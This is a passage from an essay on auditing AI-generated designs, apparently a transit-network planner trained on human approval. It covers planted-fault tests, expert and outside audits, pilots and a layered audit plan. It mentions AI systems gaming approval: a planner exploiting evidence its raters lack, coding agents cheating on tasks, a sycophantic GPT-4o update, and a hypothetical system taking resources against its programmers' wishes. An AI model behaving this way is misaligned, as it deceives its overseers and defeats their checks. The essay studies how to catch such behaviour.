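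Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The number of failures affects how far anyone should trust the unchecked proofs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model wrote correct proofs for 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrong ones for the rest, and that OpenAI's screening caught 98% of the wrong ones. OpenAI would then have published 74 wrong proofs among 374. It would have published far fewer wrong proofs if the model had usually reported that it had found no proof instead of writing a wrong one. The number of failures hardly matters for results with Lean proofs, because a sound checker rejects every wrong proof, however many it receives.

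### People with more time and evidence

Most designs don't come with a theorem, and even in mathematics, people must judge whatever nobody has formalised. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems set by experts. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after experts had commented, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but experts had rejected one it had been confident in.

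People who have already worked on the same problem are unusually well placed to judge a result. If researchers give an AI agent the question from one of their own unpublished projects and then assess its work, they probably know where a plausible approach goes wrong, whereas an ordinary reviewer would have to rely much more on the agent's own account. But they may also harshly judge work that departs from their own.

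Expertise alone may not help much when there is nothing to measure. Yan and colleagues asked three psychology experts to rate simulated counselling conversations without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' agreement was 0.35 on whether the interventions suited the stage of counselling and only 0.04 on whether the counsellor had recognised the client's emotions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

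For the transit plan, the city should give its experts evidence that the original reviewers lacked. An expert who has run a busy interchange could have a week instead of an afternoon, along with the full timetable, a simulator, and delay records from a similar network. She should list what might go wrong before she reads the planner's arguments, because they may influence what she looks for. She could still share errors with the reviewers if they all trained in the same profession. For example, if the standard textbooks leave out August crowds, she may overlook them too.

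### Testing the auditors

Engineers can find out what auditors miss by planting faults. They take 20 sound plans, introduce one serious fault into each, and mix them with ordinary plans. If the auditors catch 12 of the 20 faults, they miss about 40%, with a 95% range from 19% to 64%. Even if they caught 60 out of 60, their miss rate could still be nearly 5%. The auditors must not know which plans contain planted faults. The engineers should also count how many sound plans the auditors reject, because auditors could catch every fault by rejecting every plan.

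The same test works on automated auditors. Zhao and colleagues cite a collection of 517 records of coding agents at work, covering 54 kinds of cheating. GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the cheating in these records.

Planted faults tend to be the kind engineers think of, and training on approval has already removed many of the faults people notice. A high score on planted faults may therefore be weak evidence that an audit can find the faults that remain. Plans that the training reviewers approved but a simulator later rejected make better test material, as do networks that failed in service for reasons nobody had predicted.

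Two auditors who work separately can estimate how many faults both have missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. If one auditor finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, then the second auditor found half of the faults the first one found. She probably finds about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. This works only if every fault is equally likely to be found and the auditors' findings are independent. If both find the easy faults and overlook the hard ones, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. If the design had ten more faults that neither could notice, the estimate would still be 20.

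A reader of Kumar and Garrabrant's post proposed testing the training method instead of the auditors. Engineers can't observe true quality directly, but they can deliberately make approval worse, train a planner on the distorted approval, and audit its plans using ordinary approval. If the planner avoids plans that are terrible by the ordinary standard, the training method has worked despite the gap between distorted and ordinary approval. It might then also work despite the gap between ordinary approval and true quality.

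In a transit version, the reviewers who train the planner would see only the map and the average journey times, and a second group would also see the timetable. Suppose the timetable lacks slack in 10% of plans before training. If training raises this to 45%, but to only 12% when the training reviewers also see the timetable, the planner exploits missing evidence, and the engineers should expect it to exploit evidence that even the second group can't see. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment had much the same structure, comparing people who had three minutes with people who had no time limit.

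The result depends on choosing a realistic distortion. The reader who proposed the test asked for examples of how approval and preferences might diverge disastrously, and someone described a system that wins its programmers' approval while taking control of resources against their wishes. Random rating mistakes would imitate this poorly because they average out. A useful distortion has to be systematic, and the planner must be able to find it. Even then, the test can't detect any mistake in ordinary approval, because ordinary approval serves as the audit.

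Another suggestion under the post was to fit many different models to the same ratings, pick a plan that half of them accept, and audit it with the other half. This could expose quirks of individual models, as the control scores did for molecules. But if the raters never penalised plans for lacking slack, the models probably won't either.

### A pilot line

A city can also run a pilot by building part of the network and measuring what happens. Using real passengers and trains avoids the simulator's errors, and the results don't depend on approval if the city counts missed connections instead of asking people whether they like the new line. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was a kind of pilot, but its measures included user ratings, so it shared the training's weakness of relying partly on users' approval.

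The city should pilot the transit system with two lines that cross. A single line has no interchanges, so it can't show whether passengers miss their connections, just as testing features separately can't show whether they fail together. Two lines are still a small sample, because a network of ten lines has up to 45 pairs that might cross.

Before opening day, the city should write down what result would stop construction, such as missed connections above the 5% limit that the engineers set for the sandbox, and when it will check for that result. If it ran a separate 5% significance test every week and stopped at the first bad result, a good pair of lines would have a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year. Without a written rule, the opposite error of continuing to build despite bad results is more likely, because officials who have already spent the money find reasons to wait for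 another month of data.

A pilot can miss rare harm. If dangerous crowding occurs on one day in 1,000, a pilot of 250 days has only a 22% chance of including such a day. A pilot has almost no chance of detecting slow harm, such as wear in a tunnel lining that takes twenty years to show. And a pilot limits the damage only if the city can reverse the change. OpenAI could begin to withdraw its sycophantic update within days, but a city that has demolished a street to build a station can't restore it. Running express buses along the route first would test the estimates of demand fairly cheaply, though it wouldn't test the tunnel.

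### What outside auditors add

A city that runs all these checks itself may still hide a bad result. Outside auditors address this problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels for how far one can rely on an audit of an AI company. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

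They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing firms and AI companies, and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable firm. A company that tried five firms and published only the best report would in effect be repeating an audit until it passed.

Access helps auditors catch shared errors as well as dishonesty. Without it, an auditor cannot tell who rated a planner's designs, how long the raters had, what instructions they followed, or how many earlier versions failed. An auditor who can read the rating instructions can see that they never mention slack, and can then test the designs for it.

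But the four levels describe how much an auditor must take on trust from the company, not which criteria the auditor uses. At the highest level, an auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a city had followed its own review procedure, even though nobody looks at slack in that procedure. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by saying that auditors should be able to set their own metrics instead of only confirming the company's. But they also expect auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practices, and a developer may well have used the same documents to write its rating instructions. Their suggestion that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share has a similar weakness if the summarising model learned from similar ratings.

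New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and excludes auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in it. But it does not prohibit optimizing a tool for the figures the audit will calculate.

### An audit plan for the transit system

Suppose reviewers who saw the map and the average journey times have trained the planner, and the city must now decide on one plan. Adding checks of the same kind would help only up to a point. Assume that half of such plans are good, 40% have a flaw that ordinary checks usually catch, and 10% have a flaw that they usually miss, such as crowding in August. Each ordinary check passes 90% of the good plans, 20% of the plans with the first kind of flaw and 90% of those with the second, and the checks make their mistakes independently within each group. A plan that passes one check then has a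 73% chance of being good. If it passes all three of three checks, the chance is about 83%, and passing more checks barely raises it.

If the city replaces the third check with one that catches 80% of the overlooked flaws, the figure rises to 92%, even if the new check catches only 10% of the common ones. So the plan below uses checks that are likely to fail for different reasons. The city writes down every criterion before it sees any result.

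| Check | The plan fails if | Errors it may share with the training |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the planner with scrambled audit scores | The two planners differ | Leaks through engineers who saw audit results |
| Formal proof about connections | Any passenger misses a connection when no train is more than four minutes late | Walking times that are too short, if they come from the guide the reviewers used |
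| Hidden mornings in a second simulator | More than 5% of passengers miss a connection when one train in twenty runs ten minutes late | Events that nobody on either team thought of; the same assumptions about boarding |
| Two operating experts with a week each | They demonstrate a serious flaw with figures | Blind spots of the profession; influence from the planner's arguments |
| Outside firm with access to ratings and failed plans | It finds a serious flaw by criteria of its own | The same professional standards; the city's own account of its aims |
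| Two crossing lines, open for a full year | They break the 5% rule, or crowding exceeds a set limit | Few, unless the city uses ratings as a measure; but slow wear and problems elsewhere in the network stay hidden |

The experts' verdict should count only if they also catch at least 16 of 20 planted flaws. Experts with a 50% chance of catching each flaw would reach that score less than 1% of the time.

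The first check tests the audit, not the network, so if it fails, the city must replace the leaked tests before it continues. After any other failure, the engineers may repair the plan, but they should record the failure and test the repaired plan on new hidden mornings. The pilot comes last because it's the most expensive check and the hardest to undo. During the pilot's first summer, the platforms will include the August visitors, whom every earlier check might have missed.

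The residents' own judgement is the right evidence on whether they would rather keep a quiet square than have a station there, which none of these checks can establish. The city should put that question to a representative panel whose members did not help to train the planner, and show them the results of the other checks before they decide.
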